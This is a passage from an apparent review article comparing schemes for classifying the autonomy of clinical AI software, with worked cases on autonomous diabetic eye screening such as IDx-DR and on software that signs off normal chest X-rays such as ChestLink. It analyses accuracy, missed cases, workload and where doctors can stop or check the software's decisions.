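| Autonomous | Interprets data and reaches clinically meaningful conclusions without a doctor's involvement at that moment | Derives numbers or categories and interprets them without a doctor's involvement at that moment |
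| Autonomous, Level I | Offers diagnoses or treatment options that a doctor must act to implement | Recommends a definitive diagnosis or specific management, which a doctor must judge and then implement or reject |
| Autonomous, Level II | Initiates a diagnosis or management option, with an alert or a chance to override; may still need a doctor's action | Recommends management and gives a doctor a reasonable opportunity to stop the impending action |
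| Autonomous, Level III | Initiates management, which a doctor must take the initiative to contest | Initiates management automatically and continues unless a doctor intervenes |

Frank and colleagues classed computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious places on a medical image, as assistive. They classed estimating blood flow through the heart's arteries from a CT scan as augmentative, because a doctor could use the number directly in planning care. Their autonomous example was software that reads retinal images for diabetic eye disease.

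The CPT Editorial Panel accepted the revision in May 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to the American Medical Association's *CPT® Editorial Panel Summary of Panel Actions* (2026). The most visible change is that the classes now describe the software's output and its role in care, rather than "work performed by the machine". The association calls this a more accurate and inclusive description of how AI functions in clinical settings in *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The change also moves the classification somewhat away from the reason Frank and colleagues gave for it, because a doctor's workload depends on what she does with a result, and two programs with identical outputs can leave her with very different amounts of work.

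The panel also tried to clarify the boundary between assistive and augmentative, which applicants and reviewers had found unclear. Software now counts as augmentative rather than assistive if it derives a parameter, meaning a number or category such as an index, score or classification. Adding, averaging or measuring the input isn't enough. The output of augmentative software should match a measure already in clinical use or, if the output is new, the maker should show that it affects how doctors manage patients.

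In the original text, an autonomous program's conclusion could be a "likelihood of pathophysiology", meaning a probability that something is wrong. The revision lists "likelihood of" among the terms that assistive output may include, and autonomous output should now establish a definitive diagnosis or recommend specific management. Unchanged software that reports a probability could therefore drop almost the full length of the scale, from autonomous to assistive.

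The new boundary between assistive and augmentative software is still ambiguous. Assistive output may include the words "risk for", but a risk score makes software augmentative. A program that labels a patient "at high risk for heart failure" could arguably fall on either side, because the label may count as a category, which would be a parameter, or just as a use of the permitted phrase.

The revision clearly improves the autonomous levels, which are now easier to tell apart because they depend on what happens if the doctor does nothing. At Level I, the recommendation isn't carried out. At Level II, the action goes ahead after the doctor has had a chance to stop it, and at Level III it has already started. Under the old Level II, software could "initiate" an action that might still need a doctor to implement it. Frank and colleagues' summary table didn't clarify this, because it conflicted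 with their text. The table had Level I software interpreting, Level II also recommending and Level III also acting, but the text had Level I software offering treatment options and Level II software initiating them.

In effect, the three levels are ordered by how much time and effort a doctor needs to stop an action. Rejecting a Level I recommendation takes almost none. At Level II, the doctor has to notice an alert, understand it and respond before the action begins, and at Level III she has to catch an action already under way. Because the levels reflect the power to stop a decision, Appendix S is a better guide to authority here than the driving scale. But it doesn't specify how long a "reasonable opportunity" lasts. An alert that allows 30 seconds and one that allows a day could both qualify, though a doctor in the middle of an operation could realistically answer only the second.

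### Forty-three codes and no published test of agreement

The American Medical Association reports that the panel has accepted 43 classified codes for code years 2021 to 2028. Only one existed when Appendix S came before the panel in 2021. Most codes for AI services are in Category III, the temporary codes that let doctors and insurers collect data on new technology that doesn't yet have the evidence for a permanent code. The count shows that applicants are using the classes, but it isn't a count of proven treatments or of systems that act without a doctor.

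At the May 2026 meeting, the panel accepted codes for "augmentative" analysis of tissue from pancreatic, breast and prostate cancers. It rejected a code for software that identifies a serious type of heart attack, and another for a cancer risk score based on medical images. The American Medical Association doesn't publish the panel's reasons, so other applicants can learn little from these decisions about where the boundaries are.

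A month before the vote, a physician and strategy consultant criticized the scheme in *Some Thoughts on the Revisions to AMA Appendix S for Software-Intensive Services* (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026). He argued that the three classes try to cover several separate ideas at once, including detection, calculation, interpretation, the doctor's involvement and actions that a machine starts. He would have preferred plain labels such as Type 1, Type 2 and Type 3, because words like "assistive" already have older meanings.

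He also proposed a simple test in which four experts would independently classify 20 or 30 examples, to measure how often they agree beyond what chance would produce. He guessed that agreement would be "distressingly low", but admits that nobody has the data. The test would cost little to run, and a scale that affects payment should have passed it by now.

### Separating the decision from the power to make it

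Lyell, Coiera and colleagues (2021) tested agreement using a different scale. They rated 49 medical devices that used machine learning and had FDA authorisation by February 2020. They rated each device on the most advanced stage of the clinician's thinking that it automated, and on how independently of the clinician it did so.

The four stages come from research on human information processing. A device may acquire information, for example by sharpening a scan. It may analyse information, for example by measuring the volume of a brain structure. It may select a decision, such as whether a disease is present, or implement one. Of the 49 devices, 4 reached only the acquisition stage, 14 reached analysis, 29 decision selection and 2 implementation.

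In their autonomy ratings, Lyell and colleagues called 23 devices assistive because the clinician had to confirm the device's output or remained responsible for the decision. Another 12 provided autonomous information, which clinicians could use without redoing the device's work, and 14 provided autonomous decisions. So at least 15 of the 29 devices that selected a decision were not rated as making it autonomously. For these devices, the manufacturer's instructions left the clinician to decide whether to accept the answer.

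Two investigators rated the devices separately. Their agreement was 0.97 for autonomy and 0.7 for the stage, where 1 is perfect agreement. The autonomy figure is high, but both raters belonged to the team that designed the categories, and they worked from FDA documents that often stated who was responsible. Outsiders with less clear evidence would probably agree less. The documents also describe only the intended use, so a device counts as assistive even if doctors routinely skip the confirmation that its label requires.

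The two devices that reached implementation show that the stages do not rank devices by importance. One captures an ultrasound image when the quality is good enough, and the other adjusts an X-ray beam to reduce radiation. Both act without waiting for approval, but what they control is the imaging equipment. Most of the devices rated as making autonomous decisions were triage tools, which move urgent-looking scans up a queue. A device at an earlier stage that wrongly reported no cancer might do far more harm.

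*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, June 2026) describes software along five separate dimensions: what it can do by itself (agentic capability), how much authority the dentist delegates to it, how much oversight it requires, its clinical operating domain, and the clinical risk. The level depends mainly on delegated authority to act. Highly capable software can still have little authority if a dentist must approve every action beforehand.

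At L0, the dentist does everything with passive tools. L1 software is assistive and might mark possible decay on an X-ray. L2 software is advisory and might draft a treatment plan for the dentist to approve. L3 is the important step, because the software or robot begins to act. The dentist starts the task and can interrupt it, but a robot might guide the drill along an approved path. At L4, a system can start and complete several steps by itself within a narrow domain, and it refers exceptions to the dentist. L5 is a hypothetical unit that diagnoses and treats without real-time supervision, but only within a highly restricted domain, which would make it Level 4 on the driving scale.

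Shujaat grades each task separately rather than the whole device. An implant system might have an L2 component that outlines the jaw on a scan and an L3 robot that guides the drill, and the two would need different checks. This avoids the problem in the LASR count of surgical robots, where one advanced feature set the level for the entire machine.

The framework is least convincing on risk. Shujaat rightly treats risk as partly independent of autonomy, since an error in planning removable aligners is much easier to undo than an error in cutting bone. Yet his tables show risk rising from "minimal" at L0 to "very high" at L5, and failures becoming harder to reverse as the level rises. Even L1 software could cause irreversible harm if it marks the wrong tooth and the dentist pulls it. Shujaat says that nobody has validated the framework, and he calls for tests of whether raters agree.

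### One ECG, four schemes

Suppose a program reads an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. It reports atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke, and proposes a blood thinner. A doctor must sign the prescription before the pharmacy will dispense the drug. The doctor therefore chooses the action, and the patient carries it out by taking the pill. The doctor is also best placed to notice and deal with a mistake.

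The maker could change the last step in two ways. In the first, the order goes to the pharmacy after an hour unless a doctor cancels it. In the second, the order goes immediately, and a doctor can stop the treatment later. The table applies each scheme's definitions to these invented cases. It uses the revised Appendix S and extends the dental levels to a heart patient.

| Scheme | Doctor must sign | Order goes out after an hour unless cancelled | Order goes out immediately |
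|---|---|---|---|
| Bitterman, Aerts and Mak | Level 2, assistive | Level 3, autonomous | Level 3, or Level 4 if it needs no doctor as backup |
| CPT Appendix S | Autonomous, Level I | Autonomous, Level II | Autonomous, Level III |
| Lyell and colleagues | Decision selection, assistive | Action implementation, autonomous decision | Action implementation, autonomous decision |
| Shujaat | L2, advisory | L4, high autonomy | L4, or L5 if doctors review it only afterwards |

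The classifications differ most in the ordinary case, where the doctor must sign. The program is assistive under Bitterman and colleagues' scheme because the clinician is responsible for the response, but autonomous under Appendix S because it produces a definitive diagnosis and a specific recommendation by itself. Both labels describe the same division of work between the program and the doctor. A hospital manager who heard only "autonomous" might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the program could prescribe.

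Lyell and colleagues rated AI-ECG Platform, which reports whether common heart conditions are present, as assistive. That rating depends on the product's label, because the same output could count as an autonomous decision if the label allowed doctors to rely on the finding without confirming it.

Only Appendix S has a separate level for the one-hour delay. Lyell and colleagues' last stage is implementation, regardless of the length of the delay, and Bitterman and colleagues consider whether there is a human backup but not how long that person has to act. But Appendix S does not account for the operating domain. A program tested only on otherwise healthy adults would get the same level as one tested on patients with failing kidneys, who may need a different dose of a blood thinner.

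Smaller differences in output also affect a program's class. In 2025, the American Medical Association listed an ECG program that assesses the risk of cardiac dysfunction as assistive and described a new code for ECG measurements as augmentative. Adding a diagnosis and a proposed drug would make a program autonomous. Three programs could therefore read the same tracing and fall into three classes, although a doctor would have to act on each result before it affected the patient.

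*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes a newer scale based on capability. A Level 1 agent answers explicit requests, a Level 2 agent breaks up tasks and uses tools on its own initiative, and a Level 3 agent runs a whole clinical workflow with minimal oversight. The clinician confirms or reviews the results at both Levels 1 and 2. If the ECG program began fetching the patient's kidney tests without being asked, it could move up a level even though the doctor could still refuse the drug as before.

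Medicine still has no standard levels of AI autonomy, according to *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026). *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a July 2026 review, recommends reporting four things instead of a single label: what a robot can sense, plan or carry out; what the AI can recommend; how far the work can proceed without human input; and who sets the goals, approves risky actions, can override the system and remains accountable. A report on the ECG program would say that the AI can recommend a drug and that the work stops until a doctor signs.

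## Diabetic eye screening without a reading doctor

Software for diabetic eye screening gives a result that no doctor has to read or confirm, unlike the invented ECG program, which did nothing until a doctor signed. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the small blood vessels of the retina at the back of the eye. The disease often causes no symptoms early on, when treatment works best, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. In the United States, fewer than half keep to the recommended schedule, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

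Their trial tested IDx-DR, which its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells as LumineticsCore. The FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route in April 2018, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

### From the camera to the referral

IDx-DR is for people aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial also excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters. The software receives only photographs, so the clinic's staff have to apply these limits to keep it inside its operating domain.

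A member of the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. The operators in the trial had never photographed an eye and had four hours of training. One algorithm checks within seconds that the photographs show the right area and have adequate focus, colour and exposure. If the photographs fail this check three times, the operator gives the patient drops to widen the pupils and can try up to three more times.

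A second algorithm then looks separately for bulges in the tiny blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines the findings into one result. The threshold is "more than mild" disease in at least one eye, which means level 35 or higher on the standard ETDRS severity scale or swelling of the macula (the central part of the retina).

The software has three possible outputs. If it detects more than mild disease, the patient should see an eye specialist. If it doesn't, the patient should come back for screening in a year. If the photographs are still too poor for a diagnosis, the software gives none. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine in which a primary care provider with no eye training passes on the result. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports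 that clinics in a Johns Hopkins programme referred patients after a positive or a non-diagnostic result.

### What the 2018 trial measured

Abràmoff's team enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The company, then called IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and denied the company access to it until the data were final.

The reference standard was much more demanding than a routine eye examination. Certified photographers took stereoscopic pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the images the software analysed. They also took optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's results.

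The team could fully analyse 819 participants. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. The published sensitivity (the share of diseased patients flagged) is 87.2%, and the specificity (the share of the others cleared) is 90.7%. Both come from a statistical model, which corrects the raw specificity of 89.5% for the trial's deliberate recruitment of people with poorly controlled blood sugar. The goals were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, though the margin of error for sensitivity extended below its goal, to 81.8%.

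Most of the 25 missed patients had less advanced disease. The software flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form, in which fragile new vessels grow, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed a threat to their vision.

The software produced a result for 96.1% of the 852 people with a complete reference grade. That figure depends on the drops, which almost a quarter of participants needed. Ten of the 33 people without a result had more than mild disease, so sending them home without a referral would have been a serious mistake.

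### One thousand patients

Suppose that a clinic screens 1,000 people with readable photographs, and that 100 of them have more than mild disease. IDx-DR's published accuracy gives these results:

| Patient's true state | Software's advice | Patients | Who could notice an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | See a specialist | 87 | No error |
| No disease, or mild | See a specialist | 84 | The eye specialist |
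| More than mild disease | Return in a year | 13 | Nobody before the next screening, unless symptoms appear |
| No disease, or mild | Return in a year | 816 | No error |

About half of the 171 referrals are false alarms. An eye examination can correct these, though the patients have to make a visit and go through some worry. The 13 missed patients, only about one in 64 of the people the software clears, are harder to help because they don't know they were missed and nobody has a reason to look at them again.

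Ophthalmologists can also make mistakes in the later examination. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Lim, Regillo and colleagues, 2022) compared a rival program, EyeArt, with ophthalmologists' dilated examinations. The software detected 96% of patients with more than mild disease and the ophthalmologists 27%, according to the review *Artificial intelligence-driven transformations in diabetes care*. The ophthalmologists raised fewer false alarms, with a specificity of 99% against the software's 88%. Several of Lim's co-authors work for EyeArt's maker, but other studies have also found low sensitivity among ophthalmologists, including one cited by Abràmoff's team that found 73%. A specialist may therefore see nothing wrong in one of the 87 correctly referred patients and dismiss a correct finding.

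*Evaluation of the efficacy of artificial intelligence based screening for diabetic retinopathy* found that 29.8% of patients with a positive LumineticsCore result did not attend their eye appointment. At that rate, about 26 of the 87 would go unexamined, twice as many as the software misses.

A negative result also applies to only one disease. In the 2018 trial, the software didn't flag 6 of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. It wasn't designed to detect either condition, but a patient who gets a negative result may well conclude that her eyes are healthy.

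### EyeArt and AEYE-DS

The FDA cleared EyeArt, made by Eyenuk, in 2020. In its trial of 942 patients, EyeArt had a sensitivity of about 96% and a specificity of 88%, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings*. EyeArt separately reports whether the disease threatens the patient's sight.

Eyes On Eyecare's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system* (2025) describes a 2025 analysis that pooled 17 studies of EyeArt, with 162,695 examinations, and found a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 81%. In the 1,000-patient example, those figures would mean 5 missed cases instead of 13, but 171 false referrals instead of 84. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many appointments the local eye clinics can spare. The specificity is less certain than the sensitivity, partly because the studies handled unreadable photographs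 differently.

AEYE-DS needs only one photograph per eye and also works with a handheld camera. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with sensitivities of 92% to 93% and specificities of 89% to 94%. More than 99% of patients got a result, and only about one in ten needed dilating drops.

The paper, whose authors include employees of the maker, argues that AEYE-DS is more accurate than IDx-DR. The practical advantages look real, but the evidence on accuracy is thin. Given the margin of error, sensitivity in the first trial could be anywhere from 83% to 97%, a range that includes IDx-DR's result. The total of "over 1,200 patients" also appears to count 317 people twice, because participants from the first trial were photographed again with a different camera for the second.

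Comparisons are fairer when programs are tested on the same patients. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% in a test of seven algorithms on images from 23,724 US veterans, according to a review in Retinal Physician. In a London test of eight systems, the false-positive rate among people with no retinopathy ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%, so two programs with the same autonomy level could create very different amounts of work for an eye clinic.

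In *Real-World Prospective Validation and Economic Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, Ran, Ding and colleagues (2025) pooled prospective studies of such software. They concluded that it performs well in real-world settings, but found few studies from low-income countries.

### Who decides, and at what level

IDx-DR determines on its own whether the photographs show more than mild disease, then recommends a referral or another screening in a year. After a positive result, a clinician decides whether to make the referral, and the patient decides whether to go. The specialist examines the patient, provides any treatment, and is the first person well placed to notice a false positive.

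After a negative result, nobody has anything to carry out, and nobody is watching. If the photographs are unreadable, the specialist can take over, provided that the clinic refers the patient. A wrong negative has no fallback until the next screening. (The maker accepts contractual liability for diagnostic errors, which Hanhart and colleagues call exceptional.)

Applying each scheme's definitions gives these levels:

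| Scheme | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016, read strictly | Level 0, because the software only informs | Level 0 |
| Bitterman, Aerts and Mak | Level 3, with the specialist as backup | Level 4, with no backup and a narrow domain |
| CPT Appendix S, as revised | Autonomous, Level I | Autonomous, Level I |
| Lyell and colleagues | Decision selection, autonomous decision | Decision selection, autonomous decision |
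| Shujaat's dental levels, extended to eyes | L2, advisory | Unclear, because there is no action to approve |

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) would give the software a risk category instead of a level.

Under Appendix S, Level I fits a positive result, because no referral takes place unless the doctor acts. After a negative result, the software recommends no action, so its advice takes effect without anyone's approval. The wording of Appendix S still points to Level I because no treatment starts, but the software's result is close to final for these patients. A single level for the whole device hides the fact that the software has more influence over what happens after a negative result than after a positive one.

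### In the clinic

When a clinic skips steps, far fewer patients get a result. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the software on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff gave no pupil-dilating drops and did not retake photographs that the software rejected. Only 63.4% of patients got a result. Staff could not get photographs of 92 patients, and the software rejected those of another 228.

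Patients with small pupils or cataracts were less likely to get a result, and patients who got no result were about 15 years older on average than those who did. Practice also mattered. The share of one medical student's image sets that were unreadable fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

The version in the German study graded the disease as absent, mild, moderate or severe. It gave a higher grade than the ophthalmologist's dilated examination in 41.0% of the patients it could grade, and a lower grade in 4.8%. Hunfeld's team considers overestimates the safer error. That is true for the individual patient, but overestimates can fill up eye clinics. Some may be cases where the ophthalmologist missed something, but that probably doesn't explain all of them, because the software also gave higher grades than ophthalmologists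 who looked at the same photographs.

Leong's team studied 3,745 people with diabetes who came to the Johns Hopkins eye institute between 2020 and 2022. African Americans made up 64.9% of those who came after an AI screening and 44.4% of those referred by their primary care provider, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026). Patients screened with the software learned their result and got a referral the same day. The lead investigator believes this convinces people that they need care. But everyone in the study had already come to the institute, so these figures can't show what share of referred patients attended. The clinics that used the software may also have served different patients.

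A randomised trial in young people, ACCESS, gives stronger evidence. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports that everyone offered AI screening during a diabetes visit completed the eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred elsewhere. The 100% is less surprising because the patients were already in the building. The more useful finding is that 64% of those with an abnormal AI result went on to see an eye-care provider, against 22% in the control group.

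### Why so few clinics use it

Since January 2021, US clinics have been able to bill for automated retinal screening under CPT code 92229. *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in the US* (Shah, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) measured how often they did. From 2021 to 2023, the code appeared in 3,440 of 154,136 eye-imaging cases, or 2.2%, and for only 0.09% of all patients with diabetes (Hutton, 2024, *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*). Its use was flat, at 58 per 100,000 patients with diabetes in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023, while use of older kinds of remote imaging nearly tripled.

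These data come from the health records of 62 organisations, not from insurance claims as some accounts say, so they may not represent the whole country. Insurance claims also suggest low use. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, searched the claims of about 16 million privately insured adults from 2018 to 2023 for a set of AI billing codes that included 92229. They found 14,133 uses, of which 10,575 were for one heart-scan tool, leaving at most 3,558 for retinal screening and all the other codes together.

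Money is part of the explanation. In 2023 the national payment for code 92229 was $40.28, compared with $29.14 when a physician interpreted the images remotely, Eyes On Eyecare reports. That payment has to cover the camera and the cost of connecting the software to the clinic's records. Time also matters. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues argue that a busy primary care clinic can't spare up to 30 minutes for a screening, and that giving the drops is a job for eye-care professionals. Finally, a clinic needs local specialists who can see the patients it refers, which would take 171 appointments in the 1,000-patient example.

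## Radiology, from reading aid to unread scan

Software has marked suspicious spots on scans since the early 2000s, but a radiologist has nearly always read the scan as well. A few products in Europe are now certified to report some scans without a radiologist reading them. Unlike IDx-DR, these products issue only normal reports, where errors are hardest to notice, and leave every other scan to a radiologist.

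### Six levels for a radiologist's work

In *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* (2022), Ghuwalewala, Kulkarni and colleagues adapted the driving scale to radiology. All four authors worked at DeepTek, a medical imaging company.

| Level | What the software does | What is left for the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Nothing | Everything, from taking the image to the diagnosis |
| 1, radiologist assistance | Stores images, adjusts contrast, helps stitch scans together | Most tasks, including the whole diagnosis |
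| 2, partial automation | Prioritises scans and extracts features from them | Supervising, and approving every diagnosis |
| 3, conditional automation | Diagnoses alone under the conditions it was trained for | Being available to override it when those conditions aren't met |
| 4, high automation | Diagnoses alone | Complex cases that the software refers |
| 5, full automation | Handles the case from first diagnosis to finished report | Nothing in the individual case |

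Level 1 would be Level 0 under J3016, since an image archive does none of the reading. Level 3 looks more like its driving counterpart, but it depends on someone or something noticing that a scan falls outside the training conditions, which can be hard. Ghuwalewala and colleagues cite a COVID-19 model that worked extremely well on Chinese data but much less well on German patients, whose scans would have looked ordinary enough.

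The top of the scale departs further from the driving scale. Ghuwalewala's Level 4 software must already work "independently of conditions", which J3016 requires only at Level 5. Ghuwalewala's Level 5 adds little beyond writing the report, which is arguably the easier step.

After defining Level 5, Ghuwalewala and colleagues predict a future for radiology that fits their own definition of Level 2. They expect AI to prepare diagnoses and reports under the supervision of human radiologists, who will keep the final decision.

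### Triage, detection and diagnosis

The FDA's working categories for image-reading software describe how it helps radiologists. Triage software checks scans for signs of an urgent condition, such as bleeding in the brain, and alerts a doctor or moves the scan up the queue. Computer-aided detection (CADe) marks a region for the radiologist to examine. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) also rates how suspicious the region is or suggests a possible type of abnormality, as explained by Vara, a Berlin company that makes breast-screening AI.

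The categories determine when the radiologist sees the output. A triage alert reaches her before she opens the scan, whereas marks and ratings appear while she reads it or after she has formed a first opinion. The categories don't rank software by autonomy. Triage software reorders the queue without anyone's approval, which is why Lyell and colleagues rated so many triage tools as making autonomous decisions. Yet it gives the radiologist less information about the patient than a CADx program does. Under the FDA's definition, triage software doesn't remove scans from the queue, so a radiologist still reads all of them. On Ghuwalewala's scale, all three categories would be at Level 2.

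In September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray program built on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. According to Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, the program helps radiologists find and locate lung nodules, collapsed lungs and other abnormalities. It therefore fits an existing category, detection, even though the technology is new.

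Aidoc's First Read is harder to place because it drafts the text of a preliminary chest X-ray report, which combines finding, interpreting and wording. The FDA gave it a Breakthrough Device Designation, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation speeds up the agency's review but doesn't authorise its sale.

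### How software signs off a normal chest X-ray

In 2022 ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, became the first product certified in Europe to report chest X-rays autonomously. It is in Class IIb, the European Union's second-highest risk class for medical devices. The imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*.

Software of this kind estimates how likely an X-ray is to show something abnormal. If the estimate is below a set threshold, the software writes and signs a normal report. All other X-rays go to the radiologists' worklist in order of priority, and ChestLink labels any of 75 findings it detects on them, according to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*.

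Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* gives two reasons for limiting autonomous reporting to normal scans. Radiologists disagree about subtle abnormalities, and they know the patient's history, while the software has only the image. Oxipit recommends that a hospital first run ChestLink on old scans, then let it draft reports that staff check, and only then let it report alone.

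The threshold determines both how much work the software saves and how much disease it misses. A Danish team led by Louis Lind Plesner tested this on X-rays from 1,961 patients at four hospitals. Just under 40% were unremarkable, meaning that they showed nothing of clinical significance. Setting the threshold for a sensitivity of 99.9%, 99% or 98% gave a specificity of 24.5%, 47.1% or 52.7%, according to Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads*. For 1,000 X-rays, of which 400 are unremarkable, the figures work out like this:

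| Sensitivity | Correctly closed | Wrongly closed | Left for radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98 | About 1 | 901 |
| 99% | 188 | 6 | 806 |
| 98% | 211 | 12 | 777 |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99% closes 90 more unremarkable scans but adds about five misses. Lowering it another step closes only 23 more and adds six misses, which looks like a poor trade-off.

At any sensitivity above 95.4%, the software made fewer critical misses than the original radiology reports. But the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) notes that the software's mistakes were more severe than the radiologists'. Both can be true if the software missed less often but its misses were worse.

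### What share it closes, and what it misses

Two studies of ChestLink used old X-rays. One covered 1,529 Danish hospital patients (Diagnostic Imaging, *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*), and the other covered 9,579 X-rays from Finnish primary care, according to Oxipit. In Britain, *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023) looked at X-rays that family doctors had ordered. For *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (2026), another British study, Storey, Chung and colleagues ran a rival program, Annalise, for a year at five hospital sites in a silent trial, meaning the software's output did not affect care.

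| Study | X-rays | Share of all X-rays closed | Errors among the closed X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestLink, Denmark | 1,529 | 8.5% | 10 of 130 were abnormal |
| ChestLink, Finland | 9,579 | About 18% | About 10 of 1,700 were abnormal |
| NHS, family doctors' patients | About 4,700 | 20% | 36 were abnormal, none of them clinically significant |
| Annalise, NHS hospital sites | 63,083 | 20% | 31 of 12,422 had clinically significant misses |

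Published figures can make these systems look more productive than they are. Reports of the Danish study often give ChestLink's share as 28%, but that is 120 of the 429 normal X-rays. Its share of all the X-rays was much smaller because most of them were abnormal. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* gives 26.5% for ChestLink in an analysis of 82,761 British X-rays. That is also a share of the normal X-rays, and it comes to about 12% of the total.

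Error rates also depend on which X-rays are counted. The NHS study's 0.77% is a share of all the X-rays, but nearly 4% of those the software called normal were abnormal. Storey and colleagues estimate a clinically significant miss rate of 0.05% of all X-rays, or about one in 400 of those that would have gone unread. The second figure is the one a patient with a normal report would want, and it still seems low, given that radiologists miss things too.

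Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies and concluded that such systems are ready for clinical practice. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Only two of the studies were prospective, and the share of X-rays the software cleared ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. The software with the highest share missed 1,011 of 3,033 abnormal X-rays. In the reviewers' own Russian study, the software cleared 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays with 290 misses and no false alarms. The reviewers counted 45% of a general screening population as abnormal in that study, although they put the usual rate at 1% to 20%. They may have treated every X-ray that the software didn't clear as abnormal, which would make false alarms impossible.

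The X-rays that the software doesn't close still include many normal ones, 309 in the Danish study. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, warn that these false positives may bias radiologists and lead to unnecessary tests. Prioritising the worklist doesn't necessarily help patients. UCLH (2026) reports that LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five NHS trusts, tested prioritisation with no other change to patients' care. Among 558 patients with lung cancer, the median time from X-ray to diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that wasn't significant.

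The same trial gives some idea of how long a wrong normal report can delay a diagnosis. The median time to diagnosis was 38 days when the software and the radiologist both judged the X-ray abnormal, and 177 days when both initially missed the cancer, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*. Some of these cancers may not have been visible, since X-rays detect only about four in five of them, so a radiologist's reading wouldn't have prevented every delay.

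### What "normal" means, and who signs

Radiologists have no standard definition of a normal chest X-ray. An X-ray that is normal for an 80-year-old with chronic lung disease may be alarming in a student. Nash and colleagues want the profession or regulators to agree on a definition before hospitals use the software, and they want makers to disclose the definition they use. A stricter definition leaves fewer scans for the software to close.

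A correct normal result can also mislead. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. A radiologist who reads the request form can say so in the report, but software that processes only the image has no access to that history.

For a closed scan, the software proposes the result, chooses it and issues the report. Nobody monitors the software unless the hospital arranges it. In the workflow that Nash and colleagues propose, the doctor who ordered the X-ray can ask for a radiologist's review, and radiologists recheck a random sample of closed scans. At the error rate in Storey's trial, they would have to reread about 400 scans on average to find one clinically significant miss. A small audit could therefore find none for months, which would be only weak evidence that the software rarely misses anything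 significant. Rereading also lets radiologists see normal scans, and those who see only abnormal ones may lose their sense of what normal looks like.

Certification hasn't made unread X-rays routine. British radiation rules require a human to sign off the report, so Nash and colleagues conclude that autonomous reporting is currently illegal in the UK. The university hospital in Leiden, in the Netherlands, tested ChestLink on about 20,000 X-rays and found that it could report 15–20% as normal at 99.9% sensitivity. Oxipit sells ChestLink as autonomous, but the company's own case study says a physician at Leiden still has to validate each result, so the product is assistive there. The hospital takes 80 to 100 chest X-rays a day and spends three or four minutes on each, so leaving that share unread would save 36 to 80 minutes a day, but validation uses up part of the saving.

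ChestLink's level is also unclear on Ghuwalewala's scale, because it diagnoses alone within a narrow domain (Level 3), refers the cases it can't settle (Level 4) and writes the finished report (part of Level 5).

### One reader or two for a mammogram

European breast-screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide whether one or two would read each one. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

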